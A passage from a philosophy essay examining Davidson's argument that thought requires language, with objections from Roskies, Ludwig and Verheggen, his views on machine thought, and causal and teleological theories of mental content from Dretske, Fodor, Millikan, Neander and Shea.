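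The test assumes that the observer knows what she means by "udder". If she uses the word for anything that hangs between an animal's hind legs, she will apply it to the bull too, and the test will fail. The observer can check "udder" against "milk" and "calf", but then he has to interpret those words as well. Quine's linguist had the same trouble with the native words for "is the same as". Davidson accepts that no single link between sentences is decisive, but he expects many links together to leave an interpreter with few serious alternatives.

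So far the udder test shows the observer what the word "cow" covers. Davidson says that the "large and necessary step" is learning to explain errors, with remarks such as "That looks green" and "I thought it was an oasis". The learner takes this step when she says something like "I thought it was a cow, but I could only see its head". She is then distinguishing how the animal looked from what it was, and treating her earlier judgement as false. If her concept had covered bulls all along, she would have had no mistake to correct. Her explanation is therefore evidence both of which concept she has and that she can be wrong by her own standards.

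A trainer could reward a learner for saying "I thought it was a cow" whenever he shakes his head, but the words would then be one more trained response. Davidson similarly argues that a mouse with suitable vocal cords could learn to say "cheese" without meaning anything by it. The evidence is much better if the learner walks round to look at the next animal from behind before she says what it is, because she is then acting on her explanation in a situation for which nobody rewarded her.

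### Why one concept needs others

Davidson gave these links so much weight because he was a holist about concepts. He thought that a belief's relations to other beliefs partly determine which belief it is. "Rational Animals" explains this with a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and goes up a maple. The dog does not see this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm says that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

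Davidson supposes that this oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and asks whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, so for her these are different beliefs. Davidson finds it hard to make sense of the question about the dog. He also can't see how the dog could believe that something is a tree without having many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn.

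Davidson did not think that everyone with a given concept must share a fixed list of beliefs, or that every change of mind alters every concept. A person's belief that it is raining today contributes almost nothing to her concept of rain, while her belief that rain comes from drops condensing in damp air contributes a great deal. Even an adult with too few beliefs of the second kind may have only the ability to discriminate. Davidson remarks that someone could easily teach him to pick out planets in the night sky, by their size and because they do not twinkle, even if he had no clear idea of what a planet is.

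Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, objects to one way of arguing from such examples that thought needs language. Even if beliefs and sentences both have definite contents, this does not imply that believers need sentences unless nothing else has definite contents. She also doubts whether all human beliefs are so definite. The dog in Malcolm's story could have a cruder concept than ours, perhaps of things that cats escape up, and the answer to the question about the oldest tree would then simply be that the dog has no thought about the tree's age.

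Davidson would probably reply that the important question is whether animals have concepts at all, as he says in "What Thought Requires". He would ask what it would be for the dog to apply its crude concept wrongly, and to realise that it had. But his holism makes it hard to draw a sharp line between creatures with and without concepts. In "Rational Animals" he calls that distinction "dramatic", because beliefs, desires and intentions come only as a set, but in "The Problem of Objectivity" he says that there is a continuum of cases and little point in deciding where thought begins. He admits in "The Emergence of Thought" that we have no good vocabulary for the stages between an infant that makes sounds and a child that means something by them. If a child can have part of the network of beliefs, an animal might have a smaller part.

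### Must a believer have the concept of belief?

In "Rational Animals" Davidson argues that a thinker must have language because it must be able to recognise error. He holds that a creature with any beliefs must have the concept of belief, and that only a creature with language can have that concept.

Davidson's argument for the first of these claims is about surprise. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. He will no longer believe the coin is there, but he says this change is not enough for surprise. To be surprised, he has to notice that what he believed was false, and that is a belief about a belief. (He allows that a creature without beliefs could be startled.) He then claims that a creature can have the general stock of beliefs that any single belief requires only if it is open to surprises of this kind.

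The philosopher Donald Weiss had imagined a creature without language that seems to pass this test. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on earth and grows up alone. One day he heats an unfamiliar piece of metal and finds that he can't hammer it out. He tries again more slowly, fails, and sits still for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and can reflect on them. He objects that Weiss's description of Arthur's movements assumes what it should prove, but he doesn't offer another explanation of why Arthur sat still for fifteen minutes or built a bigger fire.

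Davidson is less confident that the concept of belief requires language. He argues that people who talk to each other must have the idea of a shared world that either of them may be wrong about. This supports the view that language is enough for the concept of belief. His argument depends on the converse, that nothing else would be enough, and he writes of this, "I confess I do not know how to show this". He instead offers an analogy with triangulation, the method of locating an object from two different positions.

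Roskies argues that Davidson's two claims seem true together only because "the concept of belief" means something different in each. She distinguishes three possible meanings of the phrase.

| Meaning of "the concept of belief" | Must every believer have it? | Does it require language? |
|---|---|---|
| A full understanding that people can have false beliefs | No, since children talk about what they think and want before they have it | Perhaps not, if studies of infants are right |
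| A grasp that the world may differ from how one takes it to be | Plausibly yes | No, since infants and monkeys react to violated expectations |
| An ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others | Davidson gives no clear reason to think so | Probably not, though the evidence is weaker |

Many developmental psychologists think children do not fully understand false belief until they are about four. But two- and three-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be strange to deny that they have beliefs. So if Davidson means a full understanding of false belief, his claim that every believer has the concept of belief is false. If he means only a grasp that things may not be as one takes them to be, Roskies thinks his claim about language is false. Her main evidence is an experiment by Wynn (1992) with five-month-old infants. The experimenter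 put one toy behind a screen, then another, and lowered the screen to reveal either two toys or one. The infants looked longer when there was only one.

Davidson could answer that longer looking shows the infants were startled, and that surprise in his sense requires more. Roskies suggests that an infant who compares the scene with what it expected, and trusts its eyes over the expectation, has some concept of the difference between belief and reality. This seems too generous, and Davidson would be right to ask for more. A navigation program that corrects its estimate of a ship's position whenever a satellite reading differs also replaces an expectation with new information, and few people would say the program has a concept of reality.

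The capacity Davidson requires must be one that two-year-olds have, since they have beliefs and can say what they believe, and one that no creature without language has. Roskies objects that Davidson never describes a capacity that meets both conditions, and Davidson's distinction between being surprised and being startled does not supply one.

### Correcting a mistake without language

The philosopher Colin Allen proposed in 1999 that an animal could show a grasp of its own errors without having the concept of belief. Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, sets out Allen's three criteria, on which it is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept, such as that of a tree, if it systematically tells some trees from some non-trees, can detect some of its own errors in doing so, and learns to do better as a result. Allen argued that an animal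 that meets all three must have an internal standard of comparison, which represents the world independently of what the animal is currently perceiving.

The trained octopus meets the first criterion. An improvement in its choices after the trainer withholds food does not show that it meets the other two, because the trainer detected the error. Ants fail more clearly. Some species carry their dead out of the nest, but they recognise a dead ant only by the acid it gives off and cannot tell it from a living ant with the same acid on it.

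Parellada's main example is the vervet monkey, which the primatologists Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney studied. Vervets have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The others climb trees when they hear the leopard call, look up and hide in bushes when they hear the eagle call, and stand on their hind legs and search the grass when they hear the snake call. Young monkeys sometimes give the wrong call and improve with time. Parellada takes this to satisfy Allen's criteria.

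In "The Emergence of Thought", Davidson mentions monkeys with three such calls and says that their behaviour cannot be due to beliefs. The case of the cow and the bull suggests how he could defend this. Suppose a young monkey gives the eagle call at a harmless bird and, a year later, no longer does so. It may have applied the concept of an eagle wrongly and learned to apply it better. Or it may have first grouped all large birds together and later grouped only eagles, without a mistake at either stage. Allen says that an animal detects its own errors in telling Xs from other things, but the observer has chosen the X. The change in the monkey's calls does not show that the monkey treats its earlier calls as wrong.

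Further observations could help answer this objection. A monkey might give the eagle call, look again and go back to feeding before the others had reacted. If it then waited longer before calling in bad light, but called as quickly as ever in good light, it would be guarding against a particular kind of mistake. That pattern would be hard to explain as a change in which birds it groups together. Davidson could still insist that the monkey must also understand that its beliefs may be false, but he would then be relying on the strongest version of his premise, and therefore on the argument about surprise.

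Vervets also matter to that premise because, Parellada reports, they do not seem to take account of what other monkeys know. A mother who could plainly see that her young had spotted a predator kept giving the same alarm calls. Parellada concludes that vervets have beliefs about predators but none about the beliefs of other monkeys. Davidson holds that no creature can have beliefs without being able to have beliefs about beliefs. The calls alone don't refute Davidson, because a monkey that ignores what others know might still be able to realise that it was wrong itself, or it might have no beliefs of either kind. But if the best explanation of how young vervets learn includes error and correction, Davidson needs a better reason to reject it than that vervets cannot speak.

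Allen said that his criteria were neither necessary nor sufficient for having a concept. He compared them to blood on a man's socks, which is a good reason to suspect him of murder but has nothing to do with what murder is. Parellada thinks the comparison fails because we already know what murder is, whereas Allen's criteria help define what an animal concept would be. Experiments can show whether an animal detects and corrects its errors, but people have to decide on other grounds whether to credit such an animal with a concept. Parellada therefore says that the observations do not strictly refute Davidson, though he believes that Allen's notion of a concept makes better sense of them.

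### A denial of animal thought, or a doubt about proving it?

Philosophers also disagree about what Davidson was denying. Couto (2022) distinguishes three views of thought and language. "Lingualists" hold that a creature without language has no thoughts. "Mentalists" hold that thought does not depend on language, though animals' thoughts may be simpler than ours. Those who take an intermediate position hold that animals can have thoughts and concepts, but of a different kind from those of human adults. Couto reports that in 2000 Hans-Johann Glock called Davidson the most important contemporary lingualist, but added that Davidson's arguments point towards a modified version of the intermediate position.

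Davidson's remarks about the stages between infant and child leave some room for a state between discrimination and possession of a concept. He might even accept such a state if its defenders could say when an animal in it is wrong by its own standards. If they could not, he would say that they had only renamed discrimination. Allen's criteria are one attempt to meet this condition, so defenders of an intermediate state could use them to answer him.

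Couto argues that Davidson was not a lingualist. On her reading, he meant to show only that nobody will ever be able to confirm that animals without language think, not that they do not think. She distinguishes whether an animal thinks from whether it is useful to explain its behaviour as if it did. We may predict a dog's behaviour very well by saying that it believes its owner is home. If the owner is the President of the United States, we could predict the same behaviour by saying that the dog believes the President is home, and we cannot tell from the behaviour which belief to attribute.

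Several of Davidson's statements are hard to reconcile with this reading. In "Rational Animals" he says that we can continue to explain the behaviour of speechless creatures by attributing beliefs to them, while recognising that they have none. In "The Emergence of Thought" he says that dogs do not have beliefs or form judgements. He also says he gave at least ten talks under the title "Why Animals Can't Think". He calls the title tendentious because he had argued only that creatures without language cannot think, and "happened to believe" that other animals have no language. So he treated which animals have language as an open factual question, but denied thought to any animal without it.

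Couto's reading is a more convincing account of what Davidson's arguments support. The problem of choosing between "the oak" and "the oldest tree in sight" shows, at most, that a dog's behaviour gives an observer no basis for attributing one belief to it rather than another. To conclude that the dog has no beliefs, Davidson also needs the claim that only language can give a creature the idea that it may be wrong, and he admits he cannot prove this.

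## Whether a second creature fixes what the first is responding to

Davidson offered his analogy with triangulation in place of a proof that thought requires language. A man who cannot move can see which direction a tree is in, but not work out how far away it is. If he can walk a measured distance and take a second bearing, the two lines of sight cross at the tree. Davidson thought that a second creature could play a role in thought like that of the second position in measuring distance. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, points out that Davidson used this idea to explain both what a creature's thoughts are about and how it gets the idea that it may be wrong.

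### Which of the many causes?

Davidson agreed with the philosopher Tyler Burge that our simplest thoughts are about whatever in the world usually causes them. Cows have often caused a farmer to think "There's a cow", so his thought is about a cow even when a bush in the fog causes it. In Burge's version of this view, the normal cause of a perceptual belief determines its content. Davidson objected that every belief has a chain of normal causes. Light bounces off the cow, enters the farmer's eyes and excites his nerves, and the chain also runs back from the cow to its parents and eventually to the big bang. Burge did not say which of these causes determines the content.

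The choice involves two problems, which Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, calls the distance problem and the aspect problem. The *distance problem* is to say whether the object of the thought lies at the cow, in the light or at the nerve endings, which are all points on the same chain. The *aspect problem* is to say which feature of the thing at that point matters. The farmer's cow is also an animal, a brown thing and a large obstacle, and he could be responding to it as any of these. The robot that carried red things to a bin also raised an aspect problem, because its training left open whether it was responding to their redness or to some other feature.

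Davidson also objected that Burge gave no serious account of error. If plastic cows are among the normal causes of the farmer's thought, the farmer's concept includes them. Burge could exclude them as abnormal only by relying on a standard of correctness, which is what the appeal to normal causes was meant to provide.

### Sunflowers that turn together

Kripke's suggestion that correctness depends on agreement with other speakers does not supply that standard either. On his account, a child has mastered the word "table" when he uses it as adults would and they confirm that he is right. Davidson replied that all the sunflowers in a field turn to face the sun, yet none of them is following a rule. A sunflower that faced the other way would be different but not mistaken. Two copies of a trained network likewise respond to every image in the same way, but this gives us no reason to think that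 either is right by its own standard.

Davidson also repeated a question from the philosopher Warren Goldfarb. If we can't tell whether one speaker is going on in the same way as before, how can we tell whether two speakers are going on in the same way as each other? Even if we could, it would still be unclear why a speaker *ought* to do as others do. The others can punish her when she doesn't, but punishment by itself teaches her only that they dislike what she did.

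Davidson nevertheless thought Kripke was right to bring in other people. Suppose someone puts a fake cow in a field of real ones. The crowd stops muttering "Cow", but one person carries on. An observer can't yet say he is mistaken, because he may have a different disposition. But his responses differ from the crowd's, and Davidson thought such differences allow for the idea of error. For the idea to apply, the people involved must notice the difference themselves.

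### Two lionesses and a gazelle

Davidson adds what is missing in stages, using the example of a lioness who stalks a gazelle and changes course whenever it does. An observer says she is responding to the gazelle, but he picked out the gazelle because it caught his own attention.

Then a second lioness joins her. The observer can group the times and places at which both animals respond and look for a common cause. Both lionesses see the gazelle, where their lines of sight cross, but each has her own nerves and retinas, and different light enters her eyes. The observer no longer has to rely entirely on what catches his attention. If one lioness swerves when the other does not, he can say that she has made an error, though nothing yet suggests that she could think so.

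Finally, the lionesses cooperate to corner the gazelle, and each watches both the other and the prey. Each can then connect what the other does with what she sees herself. If one lioness usually crouches when a gazelle is near, the other comes to expect a gazelle when she sees a crouch, and occasionally she looks and finds none. The lionesses themselves can now register the difference between the usual cases and the exceptions.

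Davidson claims that a triangle of this kind is necessary for thought but not sufficient. He describes an African bird that craves honey but cannot break into a hive. It leads human honey-hunters to the hive, correcting their course along the way, and shares the honey once they have opened it. The bird and the hunters respond to the hive and to one another. Yet Davidson sees no reason to credit the bird with beliefs or intentions, because nothing it does suggests that it has the idea of a false belief or a failed intention.

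He says that the creatures also need language, so that each can tell the other how it takes things to be. He admits that this answer doesn't help much, because anything that has a language already thinks, and he doubts that anyone can explain the difference in simpler terms. But he believes the difference shows in behaviour. Someone who knows she can be wrong will sometimes change her mind because a new view fits her later observations better, not just because other people disagree with her.

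The triangle alone therefore does little to solve the aspect problem. The lionesses' lines of sight cross at a gazelle, which is also a meal and a fast brown animal. The crossing point shows where the object is, but not which of its features the lionesses are responding to.

### Two people watching the news

Ludwig argues that a second creature does not solve even the distance problem. Suppose two people watching the news on television see a flood and cry out at the same moment. The screen, the signal that reached the set, the studio that sent it and the flood itself all caused both cries. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, adds that the nearest common cause is the wrong answer. That cause is the light in front of the screen (or the screen itself, if each viewer's eyes receive different light), but the viewers were crying out at the flood.

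The difficulty is general, and television makes it easy to see because people built that causal chain. An event can depend on anything from which light has had time to reach it. Anyone who traces the causes of a cry therefore follows one of many possible paths and treats everything else as background. When two people look at a cow, the common causes of their responses include the cow's parents, just as they do when one person looks at it several times.

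Comparing different occasions helps to identify what the viewers are responding to. If they also cry out when they see a flood from a window or hear about one on the radio, the screen is not common to all the cases. But a single viewer can make the same comparison. Someone alone can look at a table, turn away and look again, then walk round it and touch it. Verheggen, who defends most of Davidson's argument, thinks a solitary creature can respond to things around it and not just to its own nerve endings, and that the distance problem is therefore not real.

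Ludwig also objects that it is unclear what counts as the same response, since any two things a lioness does are alike in some ways and unlike in others. Davidson hoped that the other lioness, rather than the observer, could settle this by treating today's crouch like yesterday's. But we would still have to say which of the crouches' many similarities she is responding to, and adding a third lioness to watch her would only raise the same question again.

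Ludwig quotes an answer Davidson gave elsewhere, that we are the ones who find certain causes and responses similar, partly because of how we evolved. He objects that this relies on facts about the interpreter's own mind, whereas Davidson wanted to show that facts open to any observer are enough to fix what someone thinks. The interpreter also has to assume that the other creature finds the same things similar. There is good evidence for this when the creature is another person, but less when it is an animal that lives mainly by smell or senses magnetic fields.

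### One thinker at two times

Even if a second creature does not fix what a thought is about, it might still be the only source of the idea of error. Ludwig replies that one person at two times can supply the necessary contrast. Suppose a woman walking alone sees what she takes to be a man on a hillside. Two minutes later, from closer by, she sees only a small withered tree there. The two beliefs concern different moments, so they do not contradict each other. But she also believes that withered trees do not take root in two minutes and that men do not turn into trees. She can't keep all these beliefs, and the easiest to give up is the belief that she saw a man. Ludwig grants that she could make this change without having the concept of belief. But if she has the concept, she has a use for it here, with nobody else present.

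Another thinker could also provide the contrast without sharing a language with her. If she met Malcolm's dog, she could explain why it barks up the wrong tree by attributing a false belief to it. Ludwig replies that Davidson can't simply deny that the dog has beliefs, because that would assume his conclusion that thought requires language. It also doesn't matter if several of our descriptions fit the dog's belief equally well. Ludwig compares this to reporting a temperature on more than one scale.

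Ludwig also separates the ability to use a language from having talked to someone. Having a concept depends on what a creature can do now. So even if the concept of error did require language, a creature might have it without ever having met another speaker.

### Must speakers settle the aspect themselves?

Verheggen's defence depends on the aspect problem. Verheggen (2019) explains in *Donald Davidson* that someone who says "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past may be responding to the rabbit, its fur or its speed, and the world does not determine which. She has to decide for herself which later cases count as similar, and to do that she must distinguish cases that are similar from those that only seem so to her. Her words can therefore mean something only if she already understands that she may be wrong. For Verheggen, explaining what thoughts are about and explaining the idea of error are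 a single task.

Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, argues that only people who talk to each other can fix what they are responding to. Ludwig quotes her example of a solitary person who regularly picks blackberries from the same bush and one day finds none. The picker might conclude that the bush is bare, or that she took a wrong turning and this is another bush. Verheggen holds that whichever conclusion the picker reaches will be correct as far as she is concerned, since nobody else has a say. If two pickers disagree, they must settle the matter between them, and neither can settle it just by deciding.

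This seems to underrate what a solitary person can find out. Ludwig remarks that wrong decisions have consequences for someone who acts on them. If she thinks she took a wrong turning, she can go back and try the other path, which may turn out to lead to a cliff. Verheggen could object that the solitary person must then decide whether she has gone back to the same fork. But two pickers would have to decide that too, and they could agree and both be wrong. If agreement does not make two people right, it is hard to see why one person's conclusion should count as right merely because nobody disputes it.

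Ludwig also imagines an exact physical copy of an English speaker forming by chance from sand and sea water on an empty island. He calls the copy Robin, and she seems to gather food, light fires and talk to herself. On another island the same thing happens twice, producing a second Robin and a copy of the speaker's best friend, called Friday, who eventually meet. (Davidson would say that none of these copies means anything, because none has a past, but this does not affect the comparison between the solitary Robin and the pair.) Suppose that some bizarre interpretation fits everything the solitary Robin does or would do. A corresponding interpretation should then fit Friday, and Ludwig sees no reason why the two interpretations should stop fitting once Friday and the second Robin start talking. Robin's "+", for example, might stand for a function like quus that differs from addition only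 in sums too long for anyone to finish. If Friday's "+" stands for the same function, no conversation between them will reveal the difference.

Verheggen answers that Ludwig compares patterns of behaviour from the outside, while the question is what speakers can do from their own point of view. "We can only tell the story from within", she writes. She argues by reductio, first assuming that a solitary person has thoughts. She then argues that such a person could never acquire the idea of error, and concludes that the person had no thoughts after all. She finds no such difficulty when she assumes that two people in conversation have thoughts, because we can understand how they settle their disputes.

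Verheggen acknowledges that the account is circular. We can think of people as having fixed what their words mean only if we think of them as already using words meaningfully. She denies that the circle is vicious, because she claims only to state necessary conditions for meaning, not to explain it in simpler terms. That is a fair reply if the aim is to describe how meaning, conversation and the idea of error depend on one another, but it does not show that a solitary thinker is impossible. To show that, she needs an independent reason why two people can correct each other but one person can't correct herself, and the woman on the hillside seems to correct herself.

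Ludwig finds another circularity in the argument from triangulation, which assumes that something we can specify independently fixes what thoughts are about. Davidson defended this assumption by arguing that language is public, so whatever fixes the meaning of words must be open to other people. This defence covers all thought only if all thought requires language, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Verheggen replies that philosophers should not give up too soon on explaining what meaning consists in. That is a good reason to look for an explanation, but a philosopher who thinks that meaning addition by a word is a basic kind of state can agree and still expect the search to fail.

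### What a thinking machine would need

Davidson saw no reason in principle why people could not build a machine that thinks. In "Turing's Test" (1990) he discusses Alan Turing's proposal to replace the question whether machines can think with a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person, and tries to work out which is which. Davidson simplifies this to one interrogator and one machine, and asks what the typed answers could show. If the machine wrote grammatical English and gave sensible replies, the interrogator could infer that somebody's knowledge of English and of the world was responsible for them. But that knowledge might be a programmer's. The programmer could have connected the words with things himself, and given the machine only connections between words. The machine would then mean nothing by the sentences on the screen, even though the sentences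 themselves would have a meaning.

Davidson objected that Turing's interrogator sees too little of what goes on outside the machine. He wanted the interrogator to see the machine and watch it deal with the things it talks about, to check, for example, whether it applies the word "dog" to dogs. The interrogator would then be the second creature in Davidson's triangle. Even then, an engineer might have installed sensors and a program that produce "That's a dog" at the right moments, so Davidson also required the machine to have a suitable history of dealings with the world.

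In "Representation and Interpretation" (1990), Davidson asks what we could take away from a person without taking away thought, and what we would have to add to a computer to make it think. He holds that origin and materials do not matter. If he learned that the philosopher Daniel Dennett was made of silicon chips, he would not change his mind about Dennett's mental powers. He thinks size and shape matter only if they get in the way of communication.

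The computers Davidson knew lacked enough other thoughts and desires. To play chess, he argues, one must want to win or at least understand winning, and that takes a general idea of winning, of rules and of games. Ordinary desires also compete with one another, change with experience and weaken after repeated frustration, so a creature can't have just one. Beliefs depend on one another too. A computer may inform us that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays, but it does not know this if it has no idea what a flight is or where Turin is. Davidson thought engineers could in principle add the missing information. Until a system contained much of the basic information that people have, he would say that ends and strategies "are represented in the system", but not that the system had them.

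He does not say how much is enough. In "Turing's Test" he again allows that thought comes in degrees, so the difference between having a goal and merely containing a representation of one is less clear than his wording suggests.

Reading a machine's program would not settle whether the machine has a given goal. A program specifies operations on symbols, but not what the symbols stand for. Even if the designer intends a symbol to stand for winning, it may not stand for winning for the machine. Similarly, someone who copied a person molecule by molecule could know all about the copy's physics and have no idea what it was thinking. Davidson holds that, to find out, they would have to interpret the copy as they interpret people, and find it largely rational by their own standards. Anyone who believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu should also believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti, and a state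 with too few such connections would not be that belief.

Suppose an engineer finds a symbol in the red-collecting robot's program that she uses to stand for red things, and shows that changing it changes what the robot collects. She has found an end that the program represents, and she may be able to predict what the robot will carry to the bin next. To show that the robot has this end in Davidson's sense, she would also have to show that it has beliefs about red things, has other desires that can compete with collecting them, and can realise it has picked up the wrong object.

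## Theories on which training history or function fixes content

On Davidson's account, even the simplest thought depends on a language, a large stock of other beliefs and, if his argument from triangulation works, another speaker. Jerry Fodor, in *Having Concepts* (2004), found this absurd. He held that thoughts, like mountains, exist whether or not anybody interprets them. He also denied that having a concept consists in being able to sort things or draw the right inferences. On his view, a person has the concept of a dog if she can think about dogs as dogs.

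Anyone who takes this view still has to explain what makes a brain state a thought about dogs. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, required such an explanation to complete the sentence "R represents S if and only if..." without words such as "means", "believes" or "intends", because a theory that used them would assume what it was supposed to explain. Philosophers have tried to meet this condition with facts about causes, training and function. Their theories do not require the thinker to have language, so they could apply to an octopus or a neural network.

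### Dretske's learning period

The simplest causal theory holds that a state represents whatever causes it, which makes mistakes impossible. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, imagines someone who takes a horsey-looking cow for a horse. The cow causes the same state in her that horses cause, so on this theory the state means "horse or cow" and she is right. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because adding an "or" can turn any mistake into the correct use of a wider concept. Similarly, the robot that picks up a blue ball is correct if its concept is "red or round".

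In 1981 the American philosopher Fred Dretske tried to solve the problem by counting only what happened while the person was learning. He held that a state carries the information that a horse is present if, under certain background conditions, the probability that a horse is there when the state occurs is one. This connection may hold only locally. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells. It would no longer do so if people made doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began ringing them.

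Suppose a teacher shows a child horses close up and in daylight, and corrects her until an internal state of hers occurs only when a horse is there. The state now carries the information that a horse is present, and on Dretske's theory this information becomes its meaning. After the lessons, poorer signals can trigger the state too. If a cow on a dark night triggers it, the child has made a mistake, because the lessons had already fixed the state's meaning.

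Fodor called this move "ingenious but hopeless". He objected that no particular moment separates learning a symbol from ordinary use of it. This matters less for a neural network, since its engineers know exactly when they stopped changing its settings. He also objected that the theory ignores innate states. But his main objection is that the theory fails even if we grant a sharp boundary between learning and use, and lessons without errors.

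The teacher never showed the child a cow on a dark night during the lessons on horses, but if she had done so on the last day, the cow would have set off the same state that it set off the day after. Fodor argues that Dretske can't ignore this possibility, because Dretske himself counts causes that never occurred. Dretske held that if someone learns the concept of water from one liquid alone, the concept also covers a second liquid that would have produced the same response. By the same reasoning, the lessons connected the child's state with "horse or cow on a dark night", so the child was right about the cow.

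Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected the child. Fodor answers that the meaning would then depend on what the teacher intended to reward, and Dretske cannot appeal to intentions in his theory. In reinforcement learning, a defender of Dretske could appeal to the reward function instead of anyone's intentions, since it also covers situations that never arose. But the defender would still be giving up Dretske's main idea, that a state's meaning comes from its correlation with things in the world.

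### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he first published in 1987, ignores the learning period and compares the causes with one another. A cow on a dark night sets off the person's horse state only because it looks like a horse and horses set off that state. If horses stopped doing so, cows would stop too. But if she learned to recognise cows in the dark, cows would stop setting it off and horses would continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives three conditions, which together are enough for a state R to mean X:

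1. It is a law that Xs cause R.
2. If anything else causes R, it does so only because Xs do, and Xs do not depend on it in the same way.
3. This dependence holds at a single time and is not a matter of which cause came first.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs, where a bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation does not mean food. The theory also allows for concepts that really are disjunctive, since two causes can both belong to the extension if neither depends on the other.

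The main difficulty is explaining why the dependence runs in one direction. *Covariance II*, by the philosopher Robert Cummins, examines a person who mistakes shrews for mice. Both animals look mousy, and that look causes her mouse state. To show that shrews cause the state only because mice do, Fodor has to imagine that the mousy look no longer causes it. If he imagined instead that mice had lost their mousy look, shrews would still cause the state. But to show that mice don't depend on shrews in the same way, he has to imagine that shrews have lost their mousy look. He therefore breaks the causal chain in a different place for each claim.

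Cummins admits that he has no decisive objection to using two rules, but he doubts that a definition that needs them still explains why the state means "mouse". The obvious reason to break the chain in those places is that we already think of the state as being about mice. He also gives the example of Broomhilda, a girl who needs mice for a potion. Mice are so rare that she has never seen one, so she learns to catch them by practising on shrews. Neither shrews nor mice seem to be the more basic cause of her state, yet Cummins thinks that it means "mouse".

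A surgeon could trigger the state with an electrode, whether or not mice did, which violates the second condition. Boghossian argues that one-way dependence requires a possible situation in which only mice cause the state. Fodor had criticised other theories for relying on such situations, because one thought can always trigger another. For example, a person may think of mice because she has been thinking of cheese.

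### Functions from learning and from evolution

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping explains why animals have hearts. According to many biologists and philosophers, a thing's function is whatever natural selection, or some similar process, favoured it for doing. A diseased heart therefore still has the function of pumping blood, even if it can no longer do it. Functional theories of content explain error in the same way. A state can have the function of indicating a horse and fail to perform it. The function would provide a standard by which one of a network's outputs is a mistake, which the complete list of its outputs did not provide.

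Dretske held a theory of this kind from 1986. Roughly, a state represents a condition if learning recruited the state for indicating that condition and for causing a particular movement. In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) point out that ordinary conditioning involves mental representation on this analysis. The octopus trained on "V" and "W" would therefore represent something about the letters, though Davidson thought its record gave no reason to believe that it did. Lockery and Stich add that the analysis misses features that human mental representation must have.

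Dretske also saw that some marine bacteria containing tiny magnets posed a problem for his new theory. In the northern hemisphere the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards towards the north, so the magnets lead the bacteria down to water with little oxygen, the only place they can live. Southern bacteria have their magnets the other way round, so one moved to the North Atlantic swims up and dies. We can say either that its magnet misrepresented where the safe water is, or that the magnet's function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, which it did correctly. Selection favoured indicating both, because the magnet indicated safe water by indicating the field.

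Dretske replied that a creature needs to be able to learn. If it also detects safe water by its temperature and can keep learning other signs, no fixed list of signs accounts for its internal state, and what the signs have in common is safe water. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so every creature eventually has a complete list. A network whose settings no longer change has a complete list as soon as training ends. Cummins adds that even if Dretske can exclude the signs, he has no way to exclude the shrews.

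### The frog and the fly

The standard example in this debate is a frog that shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, including an airgun pellet. Its visual state could represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing, and the frog is wrong about the pellet only on the first two readings. In the ponds where frogs evolved, most small dark moving things were flies, and flies were food. Selection therefore acted on a long series of cases in which all three descriptions usually applied, much as training acts on a finite set of labelled items.

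Under Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory, the frog's state represents food. She looks at the system that uses the state, here the frog's system for catching prey, and asks what had to be true when using the state helped frogs survive. There had to be food where the frog snapped. Unlike Dretske, she doesn't require a period in which the state occurred only when food was present. Food only had to be there often enough for frogs to benefit. Likewise, a beaver's tail splash can mean danger even if beavers often splash when there is none.

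Critics reply that a successful meal needed more than food. An infected fly or a nearby crow could kill the frog, so perhaps the state means "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby". Millikan leaves oxygen and gravity out of the content because they do not vary with the frog's state, but it is less clear that this reason also excludes the infection and the crow.

Karen Neander bases the state's content on what produces it instead of how the frog benefits from it. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) summarises her view, perceptual states have content when their function is to be reliably produced by features of the environment. The frog's eye responds to size, darkness and movement, so the state represents a small dark moving thing. The frog is therefore right about the pellet, but it would be wrong if eye damage triggered the state when nothing was there. Neander also argues that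 Millikan's answer does not fit the science of vision, in which the brain works out an object's visible features before it represents invisible ones such as being nutritious.

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory assigns content according to the correlations that explain how a system reliably achieves its outcomes. The correlation between the frog's state and food explains directly how the frog gets fed, whereas the correlation with small dark things helps only because such things are usually food. On this theory the state therefore represents food, which is close to Millikan's answer.

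Millikan, Neander and Shea can agree on every fact about how frogs evolved and still disagree about which relation between a state and the world matters for content, so more facts of that kind would not settle their dispute. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports that cases like the frog's have done much to convince philosophers that the whole approach may fail. In the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan says that no existing informational or functional theory selects content as precise as people assume mental states to have. A defender of these theories can accept some imprecision for frogs. The frog's state may be about a small dark edible thing, with no more exact description being the right one.

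### A duplicate with no history

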